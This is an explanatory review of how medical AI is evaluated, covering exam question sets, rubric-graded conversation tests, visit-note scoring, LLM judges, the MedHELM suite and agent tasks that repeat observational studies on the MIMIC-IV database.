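# Benchmarks for AI Agents on Clinical Research Tasks, Compared with Medical Question-Answering and Note-Writing Tests

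## What these tests measure and what clinical research involves

A benchmark in medical AI is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with clinicians. The first benchmarks for medical language models tested knowledge, mostly through exam questions. Newer ones give a model access to a database of real patient records and have it carry out all or part of a research study. Both kinds are usually scored as a percentage, but the tasks differ so much that the percentages are not comparable.

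Each task has an input, which the system receives, and an answer key, the reference result against which the scorer checks the submission. For a multiple-choice question, the key is a letter, and the scorer checks whether the submitted letter matches it. Free text is harder to score because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual solution, a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a clinician or a second language model (an LLM judge) applies to the answer. They also warn of contamination. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory.

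In a self-contained task, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model replies once. An agent instead works in steps. For example, the model writes a database query, software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes another query or some statistical code. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches its step limit. The software that runs this loop and supplies the tools and memory is called the scaffold (McKinney and colleagues call it a harness). An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. The environment consists of the files, databases and programs the agent can use. An agent can read an error message and fix its code, but a mistake that triggers no message can carry over unnoticed into later steps.

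### The stages of an observational study

In an observational study, researchers analyse what happened to patients without assigning their treatment. When the data come from routine care, the findings are called real-world evidence, as opposed to evidence from randomised trials.

A study of sepsis shows the stages. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure resulting from infection, and doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids. Crystalloids, salt solutions such as normal saline, are cheap and safe, but much of the fluid soon leaves the blood vessels. Albumin, a blood protein, stays there longer but costs far more. Guidelines already suggested adding albumin to crystalloids for some patients, but had not settled when to add it. In *Early combination of albumin with crystalloids administration might be beneficial*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied whether patients who received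 albumin within 24 hours of starting crystalloids survived longer than patients who received crystalloids alone.

The protocol is the written plan that turns such a question into instructions. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues later studied the same treatment in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025), and they recommend that the plan define five things: population, intervention, control, outcome and time, meaning whether follow-up starts when treatment does. Zhou and colleagues studied adults with sepsis in intensive care, and their main outcome was death within 28 days of admission to the unit.

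The next step is to select the cohort, the patients who meet the inclusion and exclusion criteria. The database held 11,263 adults with sepsis. Zhou and colleagues kept those with complete fluid records and used only the first intensive-care stay of the first hospital stay. They excluded anyone who never received crystalloids, and anyone who received albumin before the crystalloids or more than 24 hours after them. That left 6,597 patients who received crystalloids alone and 920 who also received early albumin.

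Most of the quantities in the analysis are derived variables, which must be calculated from the records. The timing of albumin is the hour of the albumin infusion minus the hour of the crystalloid infusion. The SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, combines laboratory values, blood pressure, drug doses and other readings according to a set of rules. Two teams can derive these variables differently from the same data.

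Zhou and colleagues needed many such variables because their two groups differed in much more than the fluid they received. In the albumin group, 85% of patients received drugs to raise blood pressure and 72% were on a ventilator, compared with 51% and 44% in the other group. But only 42% of the albumin group had come in as emergencies, compared with 66% of the other group, so the albumin patients were sicker by some measures and possibly at lower risk by others. A factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome is called a confounder, and a raw comparison mixes its effect with the treatment's.

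To separate the two, the team used propensity score matching. They used logistic regression to estimate each patient's probability of receiving albumin from the baseline characteristics, then paired each albumin patient with a crystalloid patient of similar probability. They measured the effect as restricted mean survival time, the average number of days lived within a fixed window. Over 28 days, the albumin group lived 3.39 days longer, according to the abstract. The body of the paper gives 3.23 days, and the group averages in its table, 25.10 and 22.20, differ by only 2.90. This discrepancy matters little to a clinician, but it is a significant problem for anyone who uses a paper's numbers as an answer key.

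Zhou and colleagues concluded that early albumin was associated with longer survival. They called for randomised trials to confirm this, since matching on recorded factors can leave unrecorded ones unbalanced. Doutreligne and colleagues used data from the same hospital and reached a different result. They studied a larger cohort (18,421 patients in their table, 3,559 of whom received albumin) and compared several statistical models. With the models they judged most reliable, they found no average benefit, in line with the pooled randomised trials.

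They also demonstrated one way a nonexistent benefit can appear in the results. A patient who dies in the third hour has had little chance to receive albumin and so is counted in the crystalloids-only group, while every albumin patient has by definition lived long enough to get it. This is called immortal time bias. When Doutreligne and colleagues lengthened the period in which treatment could begin, albumin looked markedly more effective. The choice of patients also matters. In *Early combination of albumin with crystalloids administration might not be beneficial*, Teng, Li and Yuan (2025) reached that conclusion after narrowing the cohort to stroke patients with sepsis.

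### Effect estimates

Many clinical studies report an effect as a ratio. The odds of death are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors. Before matching, 12.5% of the albumin patients and 16.4% of the crystalloid patients died within 28 days. The odds of death were 0.143 with albumin (about 115 deaths to 805 survivors) and 0.196 with crystalloid (about 1,082 deaths to 5,515 survivors). The odds ratio is 0.143 divided by 0.196, or 0.73. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value below 1 means lower odds of death with albumin. The ratio of the risks, meaning the percentages who died, is 12.5 divided by 16.4, or 0.76. The gap between the two measures widens as the outcome becomes more common.

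A hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups, counting only patients who are still alive. If 20 of every 1,000 surviving crystalloid patients and 15 of every 1,000 surviving albumin patients died on a given day, the hazard ratio for that day would be 0.75. The usual statistical model assumes that this ratio stays constant from day to day and gives a single ratio for the whole period. Zhou and colleagues thought this assumption was hard to validate in critical care, so they reported days of survival instead.

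Every such figure comes from a limited sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the same study. For the odds ratio of 0.73, the standard formula gives an interval from 0.59 to 0.89. The pooled trials that Doutreligne and colleagues cite have an odds ratio of 0.93 and an interval from 0.80 to 1.08. That interval contains 1, so the trials are compatible with no difference in the odds of death, as well as with odds from 20% lower to 8% higher.

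The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference between the groups. In the albumin comparison, 12.5% against 16.4%, it is 0.003. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, though McKinney and colleagues caution that such a result may still not be real, or may be too small to matter to patients. The p-value of 0.003 is evidence against chance, but not against confounding or immortal time bias, either of which can produce a small p-value as readily as a real effect can.

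### MIMIC-IV

All three albumin studies used MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database of electronic health records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current release, version 3.1, which covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive-care unit between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 223,452 were admitted to the hospital at least once, for a total of 546,028 admissions, and 65,366 had a total of 94,458 intensive-care stays. The tables hold diagnosis codes, laboratory results, prescriptions, infusions and bedside readings. Linked collections add chest X-rays and free-text notes, including 331,794 discharge summaries by Brown University's count.

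Johnson and colleagues did not clean the data, so that the database would resemble what a hospital stores, and implausible values remain. They shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, which preserves the intervals within one patient's record but makes dates useless for comparing patients.

Patient counts also depend on the release. Zhou and colleagues used version 0.4, which counted some stays on ordinary wards as intensive care, an error corrected in the next release. Version 2.0 added state death records, which raised the number of intensive-care patients with a recorded date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. Without those records, Zhou and colleagues probably could not count patients who died soon after going home. Researchers who repeat the study on a current release are therefore unlikely to find exactly 6,597 and 920 patients.

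Researchers obtain the data through PhysioNet, a sharing platform run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each applicant must pass a credentialing check, complete a course on research with human data and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet forbids sharing the files, even within a team. Since July 2025 it has also blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain controlled datasets, to comply with a US Department of Justice rule. PhysioNet does not allow outside language-model services to retain the data, and it strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines (*Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*, 2025).

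Benchmark builders accept these conditions because few other databases come with so much published research. In *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026) counted 1,150 research articles from 2021 to 2024, with mortality and sepsis the most common author keywords. Many of those articles could become a benchmark task, with the published result as the answer key. The PhysioNet licence also requires researchers to share the code behind their publications, and a public repository collects scripts for working with the database. Li, He and colleagues (2026) built RWE-bench, which has agents repeat published studies. In *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, they judged MIMIC one of the few viable candidates for such a test, but conceded that its popularity raises the risk of contamination. MIMIC also covers only one hospital, so a good score on it is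 weak evidence of how an agent would perform on another hospital's data.

### One clinical matter in four forms

The use of albumin in sepsis could appear in a benchmark as an exam question, a note to write, a record lookup or a research task.

| Form | Example | What the system must do | What the scorer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | A patient with sepsis still needs large volumes of crystalloid. Which fluid should the doctor add? | Recall the guideline and apply it to the case | One letter |
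| Note | From the record of a hospital stay, write the paragraph of the discharge summary on fluid treatment | Pick out the relevant facts, leave out the rest, invent nothing | Free text, against a rubric or a clinician's own note |
| Record lookup | How many hours after the first crystalloid infusion did this patient receive albumin? | Find the right tables and item codes, write a query, subtract two times | One number |
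| Research task | Follow the protocol and report how many days of survival early albumin added | Build the cohort, derive the variables, match the patients, run the analysis, interpret the result | Several linked numbers and a conclusion |

The exam question and the note are self-contained. A model can answer the exam question without looking at a patient, and the answer key is more definite than the evidence supports. Zhou and colleagues point out that the guideline's advice on albumin is a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. For the note, the prompt already contains every fact, and the risk is that the model will omit some or invent others. The lookup requires a database and some knowledge of its layout, but the answer is in the records, and anyone with access can check it.

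The research task involves hundreds of lookups, along with decisions that can't be looked up in the database, such as what counts as a complete fluid record. Li and colleagues use the abstract by Zhou and colleagues to show how to turn a paper into questions, replacing its results, including the 6,597 and 920 patients and the 3.39 days, with blanks. (The study is not among their 162 scored tasks, which all come from papers on a later release of the database.) If scoring required exactly 3.39, an agent that reproduced the paper's own table would fail. An agent that corrected for the immortal time bias would probably get an answer even further from 3.39.

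Newer benchmarks go beyond exam questions and isolated notes in two ways, which Li and colleagues regard as complementary. Some cover more kinds of task. MedHELM, for example, includes 121 clinical tasks ranging from decision support to administration. Others use a more realistic environment. In MedAgentBench, an agent works in a simulated patient-record system and accesses the data through a standard health-data interface.

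## Question answering and note writing

Exam questions were a natural starting point because thousands already existed, with answers settled by examiners. The best-known set is MedQA, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2021. They collected questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the United States. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph (age, symptoms, examination findings and a few laboratory values) and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The English part has 12,723 questions, with 1,273 of them reserved for testing. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Most researchers use a version with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

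PubMedQA (2019) draws on research papers instead of exams. It uses papers whose titles are questions, taken from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers the title question with yes, no or maybe. The right answer is "yes" for about 55% of the 1,000 questions that experts labelled, so a model that always answered yes would score about 55%, compared with 33% for random guessing. This task resembles research more than an exam question does, since the model has to draw a conclusion from reported results, but the researchers have already chosen the patients and run the analysis.

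HEAD-QA (2019) contains 6,765 questions from the exams that Spain uses to fill specialist training posts in medicine, nursing, pharmacology and other health professions. The questions have four or five options, depending on the year. In the real exam, a right answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so random guessing on four-option questions scores zero on average. HEAD-QA reports this points score alongside accuracy.

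Models have improved on such questions very quickly. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on MedQA, PubMedQA and a third question set in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* and still described the questions as difficult. In spring 2025, six models scored between 81% and 96% on a sample of 68 MedQA questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that Darwin, a model from the company OpenEvidence, reached 100% in September 2026, the first perfect score.

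MedQA can therefore no longer rank the leading models. A low score is still informative, because a model that fails the exam probably lacks knowledge it would need for other tasks. McKinney and colleagues accept exam benchmarks as an early signal, but think they measure recall more than usefulness in practice. They also point out that most exam questions concern a single moment, while clinicians revisit a case as results arrive. On PubMedQA, even a perfect score would be hard to interpret. A human annotator who saw only what the model sees matched the official label 78% of the time, so some of the remaining errors are disagreements about how to read an abstract.

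### Answers graded against a rubric

Patients and doctors rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The model writes the next reply, and an LLM judge checks it against a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

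Each criterion carries points, positive for something the reply should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides for each criterion separately whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is then

score = (points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive points available).

A reply that receives mostly penalties can score below zero. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

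Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, illustrates the rule with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start insulin, and she fears needles and low blood sugar. The table uses that example's criteria and points. Answer A is the documentation's perfect reply, and answers B and C are added here for comparison.

| Criterion | Points | A: complete and true | B: complete, with an invented fact | C: shorter, all true |
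|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advises asking the care team about doses | +4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Explains in overly technical terms | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 22/22 = 1.00 | 14/22 = 0.64 | 12/22 = 0.55 |

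Answer B contains made-up medical information but scores higher than answer C, which is only incomplete. A weighted sum always allows this because good points can offset bad ones. *ClinConsensus* avoids the problem by requiring an answer to meet all of its thresholds together. That rule is stricter, but it doesn't distinguish answers that fall just short from those that fall far short.

HealthBench scores also depend on the choice of criteria. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Most of the rest concern context, such as whether the model asks for missing information, and a small share concerns communication and following instructions. A long reply is more likely to satisfy a completeness criterion than a short one, which probably explains part of why physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 13% in the original paper. By OpenAI's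 figures, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o1 41.8% and o3 59.8%. The gap between o3 and the physicians probably overstates the difference in the quality of their advice. Physicians who could see and edit replies from the April 2025 models scored 48%, compared with 49% for the unedited replies.

#### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI followed with HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians with 525 cases. In each case, the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide review of OpenAI's paper, describes how 190 physicians in 50 countries produced the cases. One physician held a conversation with the model, wrote a rubric and rated the model's reply from 1 to 7. A second physician reviewed the case for realism and difficulty, and a further round of review resolved ambiguities. The team selected the final set from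 15,079 candidates so that hard cases appear about 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Because of this selection, and because physicians were trying to make the model fail in about a third of the cases, a low score does not mean that a model fails that often in ordinary use.

OpenAI also penalizes long replies, deducting 1.47 points (on a scale of 100) for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a reply of 4,000 characters loses 5.9 points. The rate seems about right for offsetting the points a model gains by writing more. When the team raised GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium, replies grew by about 1,300 characters and the unadjusted score rose by 3.9 points, close to the 3.8-point deduction for 1,300 characters.

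Physicians in the matching specialty answered the same cases with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. The table compares their scores with those of GPT-5.4, on its own and inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. The overall scores come from *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), and the others from OpenMFM.

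| Type of case | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 on its own | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |
| Diagnosis and treatment | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. The first two columns show results for the same model, yet the scores differ by almost 30 points on writing and hardly at all on diagnosis and treatment. The product may give the model better instructions or tools for documents, but presumably not new medical knowledge. Much of the writing score therefore seems to depend on whether a document has the form the rubric's author expected. That could also be why the physicians did so poorly on a task they perform every day.

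"Medical research" here means finding and summarising published evidence on a clinical question. The model does not analyse patient data, and OpenMFM notes that the benchmark excludes work inside an electronic health record.

The comparison between companies' models is less certain than the one between physicians and GPT-5.4. OpenAI built the test, and physicians rated difficulty by the replies of OpenAI's models, so the hard cases are those on which these models did badly. This should lower OpenAI's scores relative to other companies'. But GPT-5.4 is also the judge, and McKinney and colleagues warn that models can strongly prefer output from their own family. The published scores do not separate these opposing effects.

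OpenAI has since used a second kind of test, which needs no rubric. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians, rather than a model, compared 3,500 replies written by models and by other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users of ChatGPT received in May 2026, above both the physicians and older models. OpenAI ran this study on its own product too. Outside OpenAI, the testing company Artificial Analysis lists HealthBench Professional in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and *InclusionMed* (2026) includes it in a larger collection of medical tests.

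### From a conversation to a visit note

After a visit, a doctor writes a note that records what the patient reported, the examination findings and the next steps. Several companies sell software that drafts this note from the conversation during the visit. Testing it requires conversations paired with good notes, but clinics seldom record visits, and privacy rules make real recordings hard to share. *Aci-bench* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides 207 pairs based on invented visits.

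The dataset's conversations and notes had served as marketing demonstrations. In one of its three parts, a doctor and a volunteer acted out a visit from a list of symptoms. In the other two, medical experts wrote the conversations, including commands to a voice assistant or dictation for a scribe. A note-writing program drafted each note, and experts corrected it. The team then had to fix speech-recognition errors in some transcripts, such as "high flow nephrosis" for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. They also had to fix notes containing details that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, which the notes' writers had added to make them look real.

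Four annotators marked these unsupported details, and the team removed most of them. The deleted passages include blood pressure readings, a list of symptoms that the patient supposedly denied, and the stock phrase "All questions were answered." Removing them made the task fair, since no model could have guessed the readings, but also easier than real documentation. Yim and colleagues compared 20 of their visits with 163 real ones from family medicine. The real notes averaged 683 tokens (words or parts of words), against 492 for the benchmark notes. Annotators could trace 84% of the sentences in the real notes to the conversation, compared with 95% in the benchmark notes. Some of the untraceable sentences are only headings, but others contain information that a model could supply only with access to the patient's record.

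#### Counting shared words

The usual way to compare a generated note with the reference is ROUGE, a family of scores based on shared words. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the shared part by the length of the generated text gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The reported figure is usually their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

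ROUGE scores a note by its word overlap with a reference, so it can rate a dangerous error above a correct paraphrase. Suppose the reference contains "patient denies chest pain" and the model writes "patient reports chest pain". Three of the four words match, so precision, recall and ROUGE-1 are all 0.75. ROUGE-L is also 0.75 because the shared words appear in the same order. ROUGE-2 is lower, at 0.33, because only one of the three pairs of adjacent words matches. If the model had written "no thoracic discomfort", which is correct, all three ROUGE scores would be zero.

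Later methods try to compare meaning. BERTScore turns words into lists of numbers that reflect how people use them, so "thoracic discomfort" gets numbers close to those for "chest pain". McKinney and colleagues caution that such scores can still miss negations and numbers. Yim and colleagues added a measure called medcon, which extracts the medical terms from both notes using a standard medical vocabulary and compares the two lists. But medcon does not record whether the patient has or denies a symptom. Both sentences in the example contain "chest pain", so medcon would score them as a perfect match and do worse than ROUGE on this pair.

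The results on the first test set of 40 visits show what scores well on each measure. Two of the methods in the table would be useless to a doctor. One submits another patient's note, taken from the training conversation with the most similar medical terms. The other submits the transcript unchanged.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | medcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 51.8 | 46.0 | 57.8 |
| BART, a smaller model trained on the benchmark's notes | 53.5 | 48.6 | 48.2 |
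| Another patient's note | 43.9 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| The transcript, unchanged | 32.8 | 30.6 | 55.7 |

A note about the wrong patient scores within six points of GPT-4 on ROUGE-L, because visit notes share headings and stock phrases. The smaller model learned these phrases from the training notes, so it scored higher than GPT-4 on word overlap, though it captured fewer of the medical terms. The raw transcript scores almost as high as GPT-4 on medcon, since almost every medical term in the note comes from the conversation. Neither the wrong patient's note nor the transcript comes close to GPT-4 on both measures, which is a good argument for averaging several measures, as Yim and colleagues did for the separate parts of the note. An average would still not detect a single wrong "reports" in a 500-word note.

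### Checking facts and trusting a judge

A more direct approach is to split the note into short statements and have a language model search the transcript or the patient's record for a passage that supports each one. For example, "Denies chest pain and takes 20 mg of lisinopril" becomes one statement about a symptom and one about a drug. The hallucination rate is the share of statements without support. McKinney and colleagues name two tools of this kind, ACUEval for summaries in general and VeriFact for documents such as discharge summaries.

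In a study published in 2025, VeriFact's developers compared its verdicts with those of clinicians, using accounts of hospital stays from an older release of MIMIC. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' settled verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. This comparison slightly favors the software, because a settled verdict averages out individual clinicians' errors and is therefore easier to agree with than one clinician's raw labels. Even so, the tool appears accurate enough to screen thousands of statements that no clinician would have time to read.

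Checks of this kind detect invented content but not omissions, so a note with only one true sentence would have a hallucination rate of zero. Detecting omissions requires a rubric.

Scoring answers against rubrics again requires an LLM judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. The comparison used only criteria from a fixed list of 34 important behaviours, chosen because physicians largely agreed on them. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes the training of a family of clinical models, reports that the comparison covered 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations, each with labels from two to five physicians. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation, and the comparison did not include those.

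Judges differ on these specific criteria. *MeditronFO* graded the open model gpt-oss-120b with a different judge, Gemma-4-31B, and compared the results with OpenAI's. Gemma's grading gave scores 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, but 6.4 points lower on the subset with only the agreed criteria. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient on the criteria for single conversations, and compares models only under one judge.

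Scores also shifted when Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as the judge. On a sample of 250 conversations, o3 scored 50.5%, compared with 60% in the original paper, a gap more than four times the standard error. On the Hard subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. Inspect Evals had tested three judges against the physicians' labels beforehand and found no significant difference between them. A judge's agreement with physicians on the agreed criteria therefore does not guarantee that its scores will match another judge's. The order of the models was more stable. On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than o1, and o1 higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with either judge.

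The wording of the criteria causes part of the difficulty. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply "addresses" a fear of needles by mentioning that modern needles are thin. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on school assessment, which found that human graders interpreted vague criteria inconsistently or fell back on a general impression. McKinney and colleagues recommend using the same judge throughout a study, choosing one from a different model family than the models under test, and having people regrade a sample. They also recommend measuring how often those people agree, because a judge cannot be expected to match a standard that doctors don't agree on.

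### The case for self-contained tests

These tests remain popular partly because they are quick and inexpensive to run. Inspect Evals needed about an hour per model for 250 HealthBench conversations, and a multiple-choice exam needs no judge. Anyone can download MedQA or ACI-Bench and repeat a published result without the training course and data agreement that MIMIC requires. Every model receives the same prompt, so researchers can compare two models question by question. A model may answer the same question differently on a second run, but researchers can average this out by repeating the test, which is inexpensive. OpenAI took eight replies per case for its main comparisons on HealthBench Professional.

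They also isolate one ability. If an agent studying albumin in sepsis reports the wrong survival time, it may have misunderstood the treatment, queried the wrong table, made a programming error or chosen a poor statistical method. The developer can't tell which from the final number. If the same model also fails exam questions on fluid treatment, a lack of medical knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. If it answers them all correctly, the developer can check the other causes first.

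This argument assumes that exam questions measure medical knowledge and reasoning. Bedi and colleagues tested that assumption by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient's case unchanged. In their example, the correct answer was originally "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needs no treatment. A model that reached this answer by reasoning about the case should choose the new option, while a model that relied on learned associations between phrases and answers would be more likely to choose one of the wrong treatments.

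A clinician checked every altered question and confirmed 68. The paper does not explain why the others were excluded, but in some of them a second option had probably become acceptable once the best one was gone. Six models then answered the 68 questions in both forms, with instructions to reason step by step. All six did worse on the altered form. The only two models in the study built to reason at length before answering were DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini, which fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, falling from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, although the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how much.

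Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their exam scores suggest, and that a system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 42% would be unreliable with unusual patients. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* raises the same doubt, citing a large study in which models that do well on exams gave poor recommendations for real emergency patients. The models' written reasoning cannot resolve this doubt, because McKinney and colleagues describe experiments in which the final answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it.

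Defenders of exam benchmarks have several replies. The altered question is not quite the same question. In the original, the model has to find the best of four options, and it can do so even if it is unsure about the other three. In the altered version, it has to be confident that all three are wrong, which requires more knowledge. Models have also seen huge numbers of exam questions in which one of the listed treatments or diagnoses was correct. Choosing the least bad option is a sensible strategy in an exam, and a model that does so may still recognise that none fits when a doctor asks an open question. (Critics could answer that this is an exam habit, and that exam habits are precisely what they suspect the score of measuring.)

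The results are also uncertain because the study used only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 3 to 19 points. The models date from early 2025 or before, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reasoned at length, lost much less than the other four, so the weakness may have shrunk as reasoning models became standard. The study also had no human comparison. If doctors lost 10 or 15 points on the same questions, the results for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini would be evidence about the difficulty of "None of the other answers", and only the larger losses of the other four would suggest a weakness particular to language models.

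## Suites of many short tasks and whether their scores carry over

Exam questions, chatbot replies and visit notes each cover a small part of medical work, so researchers combine many short tests into a suite and give every model all of them. The best-known medical suite is MedHELM, from a team based mainly at Stanford University (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, 2026). It is named after HELM, an earlier suite for general language models. Suhana Bedi also led the study that replaced correct exam answers with "None of the other answers".

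### How MedHELM's tasks were chosen

The team first built a list of what people in health care do, using tasks from a published review of language-model studies. With a clinician, they organized the list into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five categories: clinical decision support, note generation, patient communication and education, research assistance, and administration. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties completed a survey of about half an hour. The clinicians assigned each subcategory to a category, and 96.7% of their assignments matched the team's. They rated the list's completeness at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments, which the team used to expand the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

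The 96.7% agreement is weaker support than it looks because it mostly confirms that the labels are clear. For example, "Scheduling resources and staff" could hardly belong anywhere except under administration. Neither part of the survey measured how often clinicians perform each task or how much harm a mistake would do.

Next, the team matched datasets to the list. They used 19 existing benchmarks, including MedQA and ACI-Bench, and built five more from medical datasets that nobody had turned into a test for language models. They created 13 new benchmarks, mostly from patient records, to fill the remaining gaps. For each one, they set the text the model receives, the wording of the instruction and the scoring rule. Fourteen of the datasets are private, which protects patients and keeps the questions out of training data. Outside developers can submit models for the team to run.

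The suite has 37 benchmarks for 121 tasks. Every subcategory has at least one benchmark, but 15 of the 22 have only one, and that benchmark may have little to do with the subcategory's name. For example, "Scheduling resources and staff" covers staff rosters, inventory and equipment. In its only benchmark, the model reads a palliative-care note and decides whether the patient is eligible for hospice care, so a high score is no evidence that the model can draw up a roster.

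### The jury and the results by category

Bedi, Cui and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 37 benchmarks. On 24 of them, software compares the model's answer with a key. On the other 13, the model writes free text and a jury of three language models grades it. Each juror rates accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5, and the score is the mean of the nine ratings.

To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same scales. The answers were 31 visit notes from ACI-Bench and 25 replies to patients' questions. The team measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. It was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and averaged 0.43 between pairs of clinicians.

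The team concludes that the jury agrees with clinicians more closely than clinicians agree with each other, but 56 answers are too few to support this. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's agreement with clinicians runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On the visit notes alone, the jury scored 0.31, compared with 0.46 between clinicians and 0.45 for ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score that the team considers inadequate for medical text. The team also rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness, so a jury that rated every answer a full point too high would have done just as well in this check. All three jurors (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) were also among the nine models tested, although other combinations of jurors nearly always put the same models at the top and bottom.

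The table gives the results by category, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Benchmarks | Graded by the jury | Lowest and highest model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Note generation | 6 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Research assistance | 6 | 0 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 2 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration | 5 | 0 | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi, Cui and colleagues take this to mean that models are better at free text than at structured reasoning. They may be right, but the two highest-scoring categories are also the ones in which the jury does most of the grading, and the jury is generous. Every juror's average rating for clarity was above 4.7 out of 5. Even Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, received 4.26 out of 5 for its visit notes, though it got only 9% of medical calculations right. A jury score of 0.80 and an answer-key score of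 0.60 are different measurements, so the table is poor evidence that models write notes better than they handle referrals. Comparisons between models within a row are safer.

### What the research tasks require

In MedHELM's taxonomy, research assistance includes comparing treatments, analysing cohorts and planning statistical analyses, all of which the albumin studies required. The benchmarks in this category are much narrower than this definition.

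| Subcategory | Some of the tasks it lists | Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature research | Summarise papers, synthesise evidence | PubMedQA | Answer yes, no or maybe from one abstract |
| Analysing research data | Compare treatments, analyse cohorts | EHRSQL | Write one database query |
| Recording research processes | Develop protocols, plan statistical analyses | BMT-Status | Read a note and decide whether the patient had a further transplant |
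| Research quality | Validate statistical methods, assess bias | RaceBias | Decide whether an answer contains harmful or race-based content |
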